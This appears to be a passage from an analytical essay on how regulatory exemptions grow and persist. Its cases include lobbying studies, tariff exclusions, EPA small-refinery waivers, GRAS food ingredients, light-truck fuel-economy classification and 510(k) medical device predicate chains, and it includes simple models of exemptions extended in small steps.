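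Congress can prevent capture by rewarding agencies for evidence against firms, by making it harder for firms to reward officials, or by making the waiver worth less to firms. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress partly uses the third method, offering firms terms that leave less rent to share with officials, even though those terms also give firms less reason to cut costs. A half exemption has a similar effect, since it halves what the firm would pay the agency to stay silent. Capture is possible in the model only because Congress cannot see the firm's costs for itself, which lets the agency hide what it knows.

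Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) covers this model along with research on the "revolving door", the movement of people between agencies and the firms they regulate. In theory, an official who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it, or may enforce the rules strictly to show how well she understands them.

### Whether lobbying officials works

The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. A 1979 study of the Federal Communications Commission found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry. Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, studied moves from government into lobbying. They expected interest groups that employed former officials as lobbyists to have more influence on federal rules, especially if those lobbyists had worked at agencies.

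Dwidar and Thomas collected about 2,000 public comments that a national sample of groups had submitted between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism software to measure how much of each comment's wording reappeared in the final rule. Groups that employed former officials saw no more of their wording reappear than other groups did. In an earlier survey that Dwidar and Thomas cite, however, nearly 90 percent of former officials said that their inside knowledge helped them succeed.

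This is good evidence against the idea that a firm can buy a rule by hiring the right person. It is weaker evidence about waivers, because proposed rules attract comments from several sides, while a single firm's petition may attract none. Shared wording also can't be used to detect whether a lobbyist persuaded officials by telephone before they wrote the proposal. Wagner and colleagues argue that much of the bargaining over a rule takes place before the agency publishes its proposal or after it issues the final version, when no law guarantees other groups equal access.

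Lobbying at the White House looks more effective. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' draft rules, including any exempt categories in them, and meets with outside groups. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found in 2011 that 65 percent of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Rules discussed in these meetings were 29 percent more likely to change. But lobbyists presumably choose rules they have a chance of changing, so the meetings may not have caused all of the difference.

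Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee later compared the text of rules before and after OIRA's review. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, rules changed more when more groups lobbied and when experienced lobbying firms took part. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. That difference is harder to explain by lobbyists choosing rules that were likely to change anyway, unless business groups are better at choosing them.

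### Weakening a rule or keeping it as a threat

In Stigler's theory, an industry wants rules that keep competitors out. In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss described a different pattern, "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets officials to weaken a rule it dislikes, through softer wording, lighter enforcement or generous exceptions. A waiver often combines the two patterns, because it weakens the rule for one firm while its rivals must still comply.

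Carpenter and Moss thought that people allege capture too readily. They held that proving capture requires a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused part of the move. A high approval rate alone does not establish any of these.

In *Money for Nothing* (1997), the law professor Fred McChesney argued that politicians can profit by threatening to impose a cost on firms and then accepting contributions not to, so that the firms pay just to keep the position they already had.

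If McChesney's argument is right, politicians might prefer waivers to permanent exemptions. Suppose a rule would cost a firm $10 million a year. If the law exempts the firm permanently, the firm has little reason to contribute afterwards. If the exemption lapses every December and politicians can influence its renewal, the firm has a reason to contribute every year. Such a firm would rather have a clear exemption that nobody can take away, although a firm that has captured its regulator might like flexible rules. McChesney's theory is hard to test, because a threat that works leaves the policy unchanged. It also doesn't predict that exemptions will grow without limit, since a politician who gave everyone a permanent exemption would have nothing left to offer.

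### Exclusions from tariffs on Chinese goods

In July 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and within about a year the tariffs covered almost all of the $550 billion of annual imports from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exclude a product. The office said it would be more likely to agree if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if no substitute was available outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China.

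Firms filed 52,747 applications. Each exclusion lasted a year, could be renewed, and covered every firm importing the same product. A successful applicant therefore helped its competitors too, which weakens the incentive to spend money on an application.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, estimated how lobbying spending and political donations affected an application's chance of approval. They studied the 7,015 applications from stock-market-listed firms for which they had complete data, of which the office approved 14.6 percent. They counted donations that each firm's political action committee, a fund that collects money for candidates, made in the 2016 election cycle. Firms made these donations before the tariffs, so they were not trying to win exclusions. The estimates allow for the firm's size, profits, investment and industry, the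 type of product and the round of tariffs.

| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Product on a list of China's strategic goods | −67.3 |
| Donations to Republicans higher by one standard deviation | +3.9 |
| Donations to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | −3.4 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | +2.2 |

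A standard deviation measures how widely firms differ. A Republican administration was making the decisions. Being on the list of strategic goods can't literally have lowered the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, because officials could have approved at most about 24 percent of the products that were not on it. Fotak and colleagues call the estimate nearly implausible and say it arose because officials almost never approved strategic goods. Even so, this official criterion mattered more than any donation.

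Donations and lobbying together added an estimated 94 approvals to the roughly 930 that officials would otherwise have granted. An approval raised the applicant's share price by about 0.55 percent over five days, adding about $51 million to the median firm's market value. Firms that gave to both parties usually gained, because their donations to Republicans helped them more than their donations to Democrats hurt them.

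Lobbyists can help an application honestly by giving officials better information, which might explain the benefit of lobbying. That benefit lost its statistical significance when the researchers allowed for differences between states. Better information doesn't explain why giving money to the opposition reduced a firm's chances, and Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. McChesney's theory also depends on such behaviour, because a threat works only if firms believe that someone will carry it out. But the study doesn't show that anyone designed the process for that purpose, and donors may differ from other firms in ways the researchers could not measure.

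The study found that firms did better if they hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration before or after lobbying for them. Firms with former federal officials on their boards did no better. Recent ties to the people in charge may matter more than general experience of government, which would also fit Dwidar and Thomas's finding.

The same researchers found no effect of donations on exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department ran that programme under the oversight of an inspector general, while the Trade Representative ran the China programme with no effective outside oversight. With only two programmes we can't be sure that oversight made the difference, but they began in the same year under the same president, which makes the comparison more useful than most. Discretion also need not produce a generous exemption. In the China programme,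 officials refused about 85 percent of the applications in the sample, and favouritism mostly affected which ones they approved.

### Fifteen years of refinery petitions

The small refinery programme has run long enough to show whether individual decisions drift towards applicants. In 2009 the Department of Energy reported that the fuel standard would cause no small refinery "disproportionate economic hardship". Congress told it to redo the study and ask the refineries for their views. The second study, in 2011, found hardship at 14 refineries by EPA's count. EPA exempted them for another two years, then exempted ten more for 2011 and nine more for 2012. *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the second study "critically flawed" because it gathered no similar information from larger refineries, which was needed to tell whether the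 small ones suffered disproportionately.

The table gives EPA's decisions for each year since annual petitions began in 2013.

| Year | Granted, decisions to 2022 | Refused, decisions to 2022 | Granted, 2025 and 2026 (full + half) | Refused or ineligible, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| 2014 | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| 2015 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| 2016 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
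| 2018 | 31 | 6 | 0 + 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 0 | 32 | 25 + 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 28 | 7 + 17 | 6 |
| 2021 | 0 | 5 | 15 + 6 | 3 |
| 2022 | – | – | 6 + 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | – | – | 6 + 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | – | – | 4 + 18 | 8 |
| 2025 | – | – | 18 + 11 | 5 |

The last two columns combine EPA's main rounds of August 2025 and late August 2026. They leave out 22 petitions from two smaller rounds. In one of those rounds, on 3 August 2026, EPA granted three petitions and found three ineligible (EPA, 2026).

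EPA granted about half of the petitions for 2013 to 2015 and nearly all of those for 2016 and 2017. Congress contributed to the change. Before late 2015, a refinery usually had to show both that the standard hurt it more than others and that its survival was at risk. Congress then directed the Energy Department to recommend a half exemption if a refinery met either condition. A Senate committee later told EPA to follow the department's recommendations or explain in writing why it had not. Opponents were less likely to notice these instructions because they appeared in reports accompanying the spending bills, not in the law itself. The effect of Congress is hard to separate from that of the new administration, because President Trump took office in January 2017, before EPA had decided most of the 2016 petitions.

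Granting exemptions more freely seems to have attracted more applicants. Refineries filed 14 petitions for 2015, 20 for 2016, 37 for 2017 and 42 for 2018. A refinery, a law firm that represents refineries and a biofuel group all told GAO that the 2016 grants had encouraged others to apply. EPA also became more generous than its advisers. For 2018 the Energy Department recommended full exemptions for 10 refineries and half exemptions for 21, but EPA gave all 31 a full exemption.

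Under the Biden administration, EPA then denied every petition, 105 in all from 39 refineries, in April and June 2022. It reasoned that all refineries recover the cost of credits in their fuel prices, so the standard cannot cause any of them hardship. For 2019, the Energy Department had recommended a full exemption for 27 of the 32 refineries.

GAO thought EPA had not checked its reasoning well enough. When the auditors examined credit trades between companies of very different sizes, they found that the smaller company got a price about 2.4 percent worse on average. They could not tell whether the difference was large enough to matter to an individual refinery. Several studies of large fuel markets still supported EPA's position, and the agency continues to believe that refineries generally recover their costs in competitive markets.

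Refineries challenged the refusals and won. A federal appeals court in New Orleans set some of them aside in 2023, although the Supreme Court later ruled that the case belonged in Washington. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, overturned the 2022 refusals. It held that EPA had considered only the cost of the standard, not economic hardship more broadly, and had not proved that each refinery recovered its costs. In April 2026 the same court struck down three more refusals because EPA's reading of its own regulation contradicted the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refining Companies Win Challenge to EPA Renewable Fuel Order* (2026).

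Ethanol and biodiesel producers have also challenged exemptions in court. In January 2020 they persuaded an appeals court that a refinery could not get an exemption if it had gone without one in an earlier year. The ruling would have ended most exemptions, but the Supreme Court reversed it in 2021. In March 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed another of their lawsuits, which sought higher blending targets to make up for exempted fuel, because newer targets had replaced the ones at issue. *Court punts refinery waiver dispute* (Heller, 2026) notes that the groups could sue again.

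So far the courts have stopped EPA from denying exemptions to all refineries, but not from granting them to nearly all. A case now before the D.C. Circuit could change that. Refiners argue that EPA's 2025 decisions were too strict, and biofuel groups argue that they were too lenient, according to Frantz Ward's *D.C. Circuit Challenge to EPA’s Small Refinery Exemption Decisions* (2026).

Refineries have also fared better after mistaken grants than after mistaken refusals. In 2022 EPA withdrew the 31 exemptions it had granted for 2018, but it did not make those refineries meet the 2018 standard. Refineries that EPA wrongly refused had already handed in credits, and when EPA reversed those refusals in 2025, it returned credits that had expired. The refiners call this remedy a "sham".

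Applicants also lose in other ways when a programme has no settled rules. GAO found that EPA had no written procedures for deciding petitions and missed its 90-day deadline in 190 of 214 cases. One refinery bought credits in case EPA refused its petition, then received its exemption ten business days before the credits expired and lost $16 million on them. *Refiners seek court order forcing EPA to decide small refinery exemptions* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that two refiners asked a court in July 2026 to make EPA decide their petitions before more credits expired. Such delays could suit a politician who wanted firms to keep asking for favours. EPA staff gave GAO a different explanation, saying that they had expected the programme to last only a couple of years and that leaders' priorities and court rulings kept changing after that.

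EPA's approval rate swung with the party in power rather than drifting steadily. It went from about half of petitions to nearly all, then to none, and then back to a large majority. If officials were simply captured, we wouldn't expect them to refuse 105 petitions at once. But the last swing went further in exempted volume, which rose from 710 million credits for 2024 in the main round to 1,760 million for 2025. A future administration that wanted to refuse every petition would also have to overcome the 2024 ruling.

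EPA may now be changing who pays for exemptions. In October 2026 it proposed to add all of the volume it had exempted for 2025 to other refiners' requirements for 2026 and 2027. *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (Cavale, 2026) quotes the head of an ethanol trade association, who thought most of the exemptions unjustified but said the plan would help to offset lost demand. If EPA adopts the plan, biofuel producers will have less reason to fight exemptions and larger refiners will have more. Some of those larger refiners also own small refineries, so they would still seek exemptions for those plants while paying for other refineries' exemptions at their larger ones.

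### When the applicant decides

For food ingredients in the United States, the applicant can even judge its own case. A company normally needs FDA approval before it uses a new additive, but the law exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The exemption makes sense for ingredients such as vinegar, which people have eaten for centuries, but the company itself may decide that its ingredient qualifies. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have been able to do this for nearly 70 years without telling the FDA.

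A company can choose whether to notify the FDA that it has classed an ingredient as safe. If it doesn't, there is no petition to examine and no decision that a consumer group could challenge in court. Nobody has to influence an official, because none is involved. The exemption can grow each time a company classes another ingredient as safe, and the FDA can't measure the growth because it doesn't know how many ingredients companies have added this way.

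In August 2026, the FDA proposed making notification compulsory. Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, reports that in October officials were still inviting comments and repeated that qualifying ingredients would remain exempt from approval. The FDA would therefore receive a list of new exempt ingredients without having to approve them. Officials could at least object, and outsiders would know which ingredients to ask about.

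The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, supports the proposal but says it lacks clear means of enforcement and leaves out the thousands of chemicals already in food. The group wants New York to deal with those existing chemicals (CSPI, 2026). The state legislature has passed a bill that would make manufacturers disclose the safety evidence for ingredients that never went through the FDA's formal review, and in August 2026 the bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

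## How small extensions add up

A firm that wins a waiver or a change of definition also sets a precedent that the next firm can cite. Suppose the country that requires smoke filters on furnaces exempts bakeries. A biscuit factory argues that its ovens work like a bakery's, and the ministry exempts it too. A frozen-pizza maker then compares itself with the biscuit factory, and a plant that cooks ready meals compares itself with the pizza maker. The ministry might well have refused the ready-meal plant if the plant had applied when only bakeries were exempt.

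Boundary lobbying often takes this form, and it can go on for decades because there is always another firm just outside the line. But any of these decisions could be the last, so we need to know why one extension would make another more likely.

### Why one extension helps the next

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, examined how a decision you might accept can make other people more likely to later take one you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another study of slippery slope arguments, stresses that an outcome can become more likely without becoming probable, let alone inevitable. In *Slippery Slope June*, a version of his article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh points out that the slippery slope metaphor suggests a single mechanism when there are many.

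One route is equal treatment. Suppose a parliament of 100 members votes on the smoke filter rule, and the members fall into four groups.

| Members | What they care about | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Helping industry | Exempt bakeries and factories; bakeries only; nobody |
| 30 | Sparing small bakeries | Bakeries only; nobody; bakeries and factories |
| 20 | Treating similar firms alike | Nobody; bakeries and factories; bakeries only |
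| 15 | Clean air | Nobody; bakeries only; bakeries and factories |

Parliament first votes 65 to 35 to exempt bakeries. It then votes 55 to 45 to add the biscuit factories. The 20 members who care about equal treatment opposed the first exemption, but now that it exists they would rather extend it than leave similar firms under different rules. Yet 65 members would prefer no exemptions to both. They could win a vote to end both exemptions if someone called one, so the outcome also depends on who decides what parliament votes on.

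Volokh calls the preferences of people like these 20 members "multi-peaked" because they like the middle option least. Officials who decide individual cases face the same pressure, and it can be stronger for them because a refused applicant can ask a court why a similar firm got a different answer.

People also tend to let small changes pass. A legislator who fights a minor adjustment can look petty or extreme. Each change that passes then becomes the starting point for the next proposal. If parliament raises a size limit by 10 percent ten times, the limit ends up 159 percent higher.

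An extension can also shift political power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting noncitizens vote, which could lead to more benefits for noncitizens. Exemptions leave some firms with more money and employees than they would otherwise have, rather than adding voters. Winning an exemption may also persuade legislators that the lobby behind it is strong. But firms that already hold an exemption may use their new influence to keep others out, so the shift in power may not widen the exemption further.

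Finally, one decision can make the next one easier to carry out. A ministry that has set up an office, a form and a test for exempting bakeries needs little extra effort to process exemptions for biscuit factories. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* advises legislators and voters to ask how a proposal would change the cost of later ones.

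Slippery slopes can also lead to stricter rules. Volokh describes an "enforcement need" slope, in which people who were lukewarm about a law want it enforced harder once others openly flout it. An exemption that makes a rule easy to evade could turn such people against the exemption. Slippery slopes therefore explain why one decision leads to another, but not why the later decisions should favour exemptions more often than stricter rules.

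### Activity that moves to the exempt side

An exemption can grow without any further decision when business moves into it, as it did when fuel blenders set themselves up as refiners. The economist Charles Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that this is a general problem with regulation that "actually bites", because it puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, and customers and activity then move to the unregulated firms.

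Suppose a rule covers 80 percent of an industry's output, and each year a tenth of the regulated output moves to exempt firms. After three years the exempt share has risen from 20 to about 42 percent. Output moves because complying with the rule costs money, so a stricter rule tends to drive more activity into whatever it exempts, unless it also makes the exemption harder to enter.

Goodhart applied the argument to "narrow banking", the idea of letting deposit-taking banks hold only very safe assets. In good times, savers would have a reason to move their money to institutions outside the boundary that paid more interest, and in a crisis they would want to move it back. The rule would protect the banks while risk built up outside the boundary.

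The movement of customers also gives regulated firms an argument for relief. A bank that loses customers to an unregulated rival can complain of unfair competition, and Goodhart accepted that such complaints are valid up to a point. The government can respond by regulating the rival or by loosening the rule for the bank. If it loosens the rule, the exemption widens because customers left, even though the bank may not have asked for relief before then.

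### Splitting one loss into ten

A firm that expects opposition may do better to ask for an exemption in parts. Suppose the full exemption would cost its opponents $300 million, and a campaign certain to stop any one request costs $50 million. If the firm asks for everything at once, the opponents campaign and win. If it asks for a tenth at a time, each step costs the opponents only $30 million, which is less than the cost of a campaign. The opponents let all ten steps pass and lose $300 million.

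More generally, if the total loss is *L*, a campaign costs *C* and the firms split the exemption into *n* equal steps, opponents who look at one step at a time stay out when:

*L* / *n* < *C*

With these numbers, seven steps are enough. If a campaign works only half the time, its expected benefit is halved and four steps are enough. The model assumes that a campaign against a smaller step costs about the same. That is plausible where opponents have to find members, raise money and learn the subject before they can act.

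The firms can't split the exemption without limit, because each request costs them money too. If the whole exemption is worth $200 million to them and each request costs $5 million in lawyers and lobbyists, they gain nothing by splitting it into 40 or more steps. They can therefore use between 7 and 39 steps.

Now suppose the opponents already have a permanent organisation with expert staff, so that a campaign costs $5 million instead of $50 million. The firms would need more than 60 steps to keep each one too small to justify a campaign, and each step would cost them more than it was worth. The strategy then fails, even though the opponents have no more at stake than before.

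This model doesn't explain why opponents who have lost $300 million after ten steps wouldn't spend $50 million to win it all back. They won't if reversal is much harder than prevention. With a 10 percent chance of success, the campaign has an expected benefit of only $30 million, and it becomes worthwhile only when the chance is above one in six. Splitting an extension into small steps therefore works only if exemptions are hard to take away once firms have them.

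### Twenty rounds

The chance of reversal also determines how fast an exemption grows over time. Suppose that in each round of lobbying there is a chance *p* that the exempt share of an activity rises by *s* percentage points, and a chance *r* that it falls by the same amount. The expected growth per round is:

*s* × (*p* − *r*)

If *s* is 3 points, *p* is 40 percent and *r* is 10 percent, the exempt share grows by an average of 0.9 points per round. An exemption that initially covers 20 percent of the activity would cover an average of 38 percent after 20 rounds. Half of the rounds produce no change, so the people involved might not notice the trend.

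The chance of extension probably changes as the exemption grows. It could rise, because each extension adds a precedent and leaves fewer firms to defend the rule. It could also fall, because the activity that remains regulated may be the most harmful, or because the firms still bound by the rule may organise against further exceptions. The table shows what happens if *p* rises or falls by 1 percentage point for each point added to the exempt share.

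| Expected exempt share | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extension stays at 40% | 24.5% | 29.0% | 38.0% |
| Chance rises with the exempt share | 24.8% | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Chance falls with the exempt share | 24.2% | 27.9% | 33.7% |

In the last row, growth slows and eventually stops at 50 percent, where extensions are no more likely than reversals. This resembles Peltzman's politician, who stops granting favours when the next one would lose as many votes as it wins. In the middle row, growth slows only when almost everything is exempt. A regulator would want to know which row described its situation, but after ten rounds the three differ by less than 3 percentage points.

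Chance makes them even harder to tell apart. In the first row, the share after ten rounds would typically be about 6 points above or below its average. An exemption can also grow by chance alone. If extension and reversal each have a 25 percent chance in each round, the expected growth is zero, but about one exemption in five would still be at least 9 points larger after 20 rounds. People who study only the exemptions that grew would therefore find plenty of cases whether or not exemptions tend to grow.

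Reversals may also be larger than extensions. If an extension adds 3 points with a 40 percent chance and a reversal removes 12 points with a 10 percent chance, the two cancel out on average. The exemption would then widen slowly for long periods and occasionally narrow sharply, and someone who watched it only between reversals would think that it always grew.

### Whether opponents fight the first step

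The splitting model assumes that opponents judge each step separately. Opponents who foresaw the whole sequence should fight the first step even though it costs them only $30 million, because losing it may lead to another $270 million of losses. If a win would stop the sequence for good, the $50 million campaign is worthwhile when they think the other nine steps have more than about a 7 percent chance of following. If the campaign has only a 50 percent chance of success, that threshold rises to about 26 percent.

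These numbers assume that a victory is permanent, and on that assumption splitting seems unlikely ever to succeed against well-informed opponents. But the firms can often try again the next year. Suppose that losing the first step would immediately cost the opponents the full $300 million. If they win and the firms succeed a year later, the opponents have only postponed the loss. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a one-year delay is worth about $14 million, far less than the cost of the campaign. A victory must last about four years to be worth $50 million.

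The calculation also treats the opponents as one person. If they are 100 million people who each lose $3, foresight doesn't help much, because each of them still prefers that somebody else pay for the campaign. So opponents are most likely to fight a first step when they are already organised, when a win would last, and when the first step would lead to the others. The ethanol producers who sued over refinery exemptions were already organised, but they had less hope of a lasting win because refineries could petition again every year.

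Some people may oppose a first step that they think is a good idea. In the parliament of 100, the 30 members who want to spare small bakeries can foresee that factories will come next. They prefer no exemptions to exemptions for both, so they vote against the bakery exemption, and it fails by 35 to 65. The country goes without an exemption that most members thought was right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency". People who can't work out where a proposal might lead may also follow a simpler rule and oppose it because of who supports it.

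The 30 members would vote for the bakeries if parliament could promise to stop there. Volokh thinks a constitution can sometimes serve as that promise, because it can prevent an ordinary majority from taking the later step. An ordinary statute gives less assurance, because the next parliament can amend it.

Verbal assurances are weaker still. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was "no 'slippery slope'" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission's main concern was to keep minors away from cigarette machines. The same commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official may well have been sincere, but she could speak only for the commission as it then stood. This is a single case, which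 Volokh chose because the slide happened, and it concerns a rule that grew stricter. Still, it shows why opponents might discount a promise that an exemption will go no further.

### Light trucks

US fuel economy rules show how small extensions can add up over nearly fifty years. After the 1970s oil embargo, Congress required each carmaker's fleet to reach an average number of miles per gallon, with separate standards for cars and light trucks. Trucks have a looser standard because vehicles built for hauling are heavier, so the truck category works as a partial exemption. The law defines a car as a vehicle made "primarily" to carry up to ten people, unless it has a significant feature for off-road use and either four-wheel drive or a gross weight rating above 6,000 pounds (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2025).

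In 1977, NHTSA had to decide what "primarily" meant in the definition of a car as a vehicle made primarily to carry passengers. It chose "chiefly", according to its 2025 proposal to redraw the vehicle categories, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*. If it had chosen "substantially", almost every vehicle would have counted as a car, since nearly all of them carry passengers. NHTSA then treated some passenger vans as trucks because they shared a chassis, springs and suspension with cargo vans, and because owners could remove the seats to leave a flat floor for cargo.

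The agency later widened this category to include vehicles with three rows of seats if the seats folded flat, even if they were not removed. By the 2020s, according to NHTSA, no light-duty vehicle was a version of a cargo van in the 1977 sense, but the category still covered family vehicles with folding seats. A passenger van resembled a cargo van, and a minivan resembled a passenger van, but a modern three-row crossover, built like a taller car, has little in common with a cargo van. NHTSA now thinks that a third row of seats suggests a vehicle for carrying people.

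Carmakers had a strong incentive to get vehicles classified as light trucks. In the late 1990s, cars had to average 27.5 mpg and light trucks 20.7. Suppose a company makes 100,000 cars that get 28 mpg, 20,000 station wagons that get 24, and 100,000 trucks that get 20.5. With the wagons counted as cars, its cars average 27.2 mpg and its trucks 20.5, so it misses both standards. If it replaces the wagons with minivans that get 24 mpg but count as trucks, its cars average 28 and its trucks about 21.0, so it meets both. The vehicles use as much fuel as before. NHTSA says that the separate standards led manufacturers to almost eliminate station wagons in favour of minivans and crossovers.

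Light trucks made up about a fifth of new vehicles in the mid-1970s and about half in the mid-2000s. In its 2025 proposal, NHTSA said that 68 percent of the light-duty fleet met the definition of a light truck, and that most of these vehicles cannot realistically be driven off road and have little value for moving cargo.

The rules did not cause all of that growth. Buyers liked tall vehicles, and families might have stopped buying station wagons under any rules. The off-road test provides better evidence that carmakers designed vehicles to fit the definition. A vehicle with four-wheel drive or a high enough weight rating could qualify by meeting four of five ground clearance requirements. Among vehicles that met exactly four, NHTSA found that 98.9 percent failed on approach angle, which determines how steep an obstacle a vehicle can meet without scraping its front end. The minimum is 28 degrees,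 but some models had angles as low as 14 because a low front reduces air resistance.

The concentration of failures at the 28-degree angle may suggest that vehicles did not qualify by accident, but 28 degrees is also the most demanding of the angles, so tall vehicles with ordinary front ends would tend to fail there anyway. The measurements alone therefore do not establish NHTSA's claim that manufacturers added the other clearances for the "sole purpose" of reaching the truck category. The agency also had a reason to make the distortion look large, because it was arguing for a rollback of the standards it blamed for distorting the market.

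In September 2026 NHTSA reversed much of the growth with its final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which changes both the standards and the classification. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* that from model year 2030 a vehicle that relies on the off-road test will have to pass all four remaining measurements. The government expects the fleet to change from about 70 percent trucks to about 70 percent cars, with no change in what people drive. Vehicles that can tow or carry heavy loads keep a separate route into the truck category. S&P Global expected that route, as proposed, to help some versions of large SUVs such as the Chevrolet Tahoe, but probably not the Ford Explorer or the Hyundai Palisade.

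The privilege had lost most of its value by the time of the reversal. According to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), Congress had set the fines for missing the standards to zero in July 2025, and the same final rule cut the fleet average expected for 2031 from 50.4 mpg to about 34.9. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) had already repealed the separate greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Carmakers' main trade group welcomed the direction of the new rule.

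Some companies still lose from the change. NHTSA's model puts Hyundai's required average at 34.9 mpg for 2029 and 38.5 mpg for 2030, mostly because popular SUVs will count as cars, as 송 explains. But without fines, Hyundai has little reason to spend money fighting the change. If Congress restored the fines, the old definition would again be worth a lot to carmakers, giving them a reason to press for it.

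The truck category fits the model of small extensions and rare, large reversals. Its share rose for decades and will fall by about 40 percentage points in a single step. But the rule no longer carries a penalty, so the smaller exemption does not make the regime stricter. Anyone who measured only the exempt share would conclude that fuel economy policy tightened sharply in a year when the government loosened it.

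### Medical devices

A medical device qualifies for the FDA's lighter review, called 510(k) after a section of the law, if it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already exempt from full review. When Congress first required the FDA to review devices in 1976, it let those already on sale stay on the market, and companies could compare new devices with them. A new device cleared this way can then serve as the point of comparison, or predicate, for another.

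A device under review needs to resemble only its predicate, not the first device in the chain, so keeping the difference small at each step doesn't limit the total. Suppose each new version of an implant is 95 percent as strong as the one before, and the FDA accepts each one as equivalent. After ten versions, the implant has about 60 percent of the original strength. Real reviews consider more than one property, and a change can be an improvement, so chains don't have to drift towards worse devices.

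Surgical meshes, which support weak tissue, show how long the chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these devices back through their predicates. One mesh from before 1976, Mersilene, had 183 descendants, and ten others had more than 100 each. The researchers looked for public evidence on these 11 meshes. Two were on sale before the law existed, so the FDA's website had no information about their safety. The FDA's database had no summary for another six. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without details or results and presented no clinical data.

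Without the missing summaries, outsiders can't check most of the comparisons on which later meshes rely. The FDA may have received data that it did not publish, so the gaps don't prove that it saw no evidence. But a doctor who doubted the newest mesh would have to go back through many clearances, and would find little to read about several of them.

The FDA has also used the route for devices that Congress meant to exclude. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports GAO's finding that companies made 13,199 submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices between 2003 and 2007, and the FDA cleared 90 percent. In the same years, the FDA considered 342 submissions for high-risk devices under the lighter route and cleared 228. GAO concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to a lower risk class or require the full review.

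With about 2,700 submissions a year, few clearances could justify a campaign by patients or consumer groups, since each concerns a single product and most are probably harmless. This is close to the splitting model, except that nobody has to plan it. Companies file separately because they have separate products, and the steps stay small because the test rewards small differences.

The evidence on whether the lighter route lets in worse devices is less clear than its critics suggest. The review also describes a study of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious class. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 percent) had come through the 510(k) route, and another 8 were exempt from review. The researchers thought a full review might have revealed some of the risks earlier.

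But 71 percent is not high, because only about 1 percent of devices go through the full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 and compared a device's chance of recall under each type of review. Within nine years, companies had recalled 12.6 percent of the 510(k) devices and 32.0 percent of those that went through the full review. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent.

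These numbers don't show that the lighter route is safer either, because the two routes handle different devices and recalls count only the faults that somebody noticed. The full review handles the riskiest devices, such as implants that keep patients alive, so we would expect more recalls among them even if the review caught many faults. Recall rates also vary by device type within the lighter route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covered 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 and found a recall rate of 6.2 percent for plastic surgery devices and 11.4 percent for all others.

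A better test of the chains would be whether, among devices of the same type and risk, those far from the original predicate fail more often than those close to it. Comparing the two review routes can't show this, because a 510(k) device may be a near copy of a well-tested product or the result of a long series of changes.

The chains now extend to software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all AI-enabled medical devices on the US market came through the 510(k) route. This route does not require prospective tests on patients, and many of these devices reached the market with little or no clinical evaluation. Congress wrote the equivalence test for a market in which a new device was usually a modified version of an older physical one. No official had to decide that the test should also cover AI as a class, because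 each product needed only a sufficiently similar predicate.

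## Exemptions granted to get a law passed, and why they last

When Congress passed the medical device law of 1976, it exempted devices already on sale, just as it had exempted existing plants in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Sponsors often include such exemptions because they expect the bill to fail without them. The exemptions can last for decades after the vote, and their holders can spend that time trying to widen them or keep others out.

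### Buying votes

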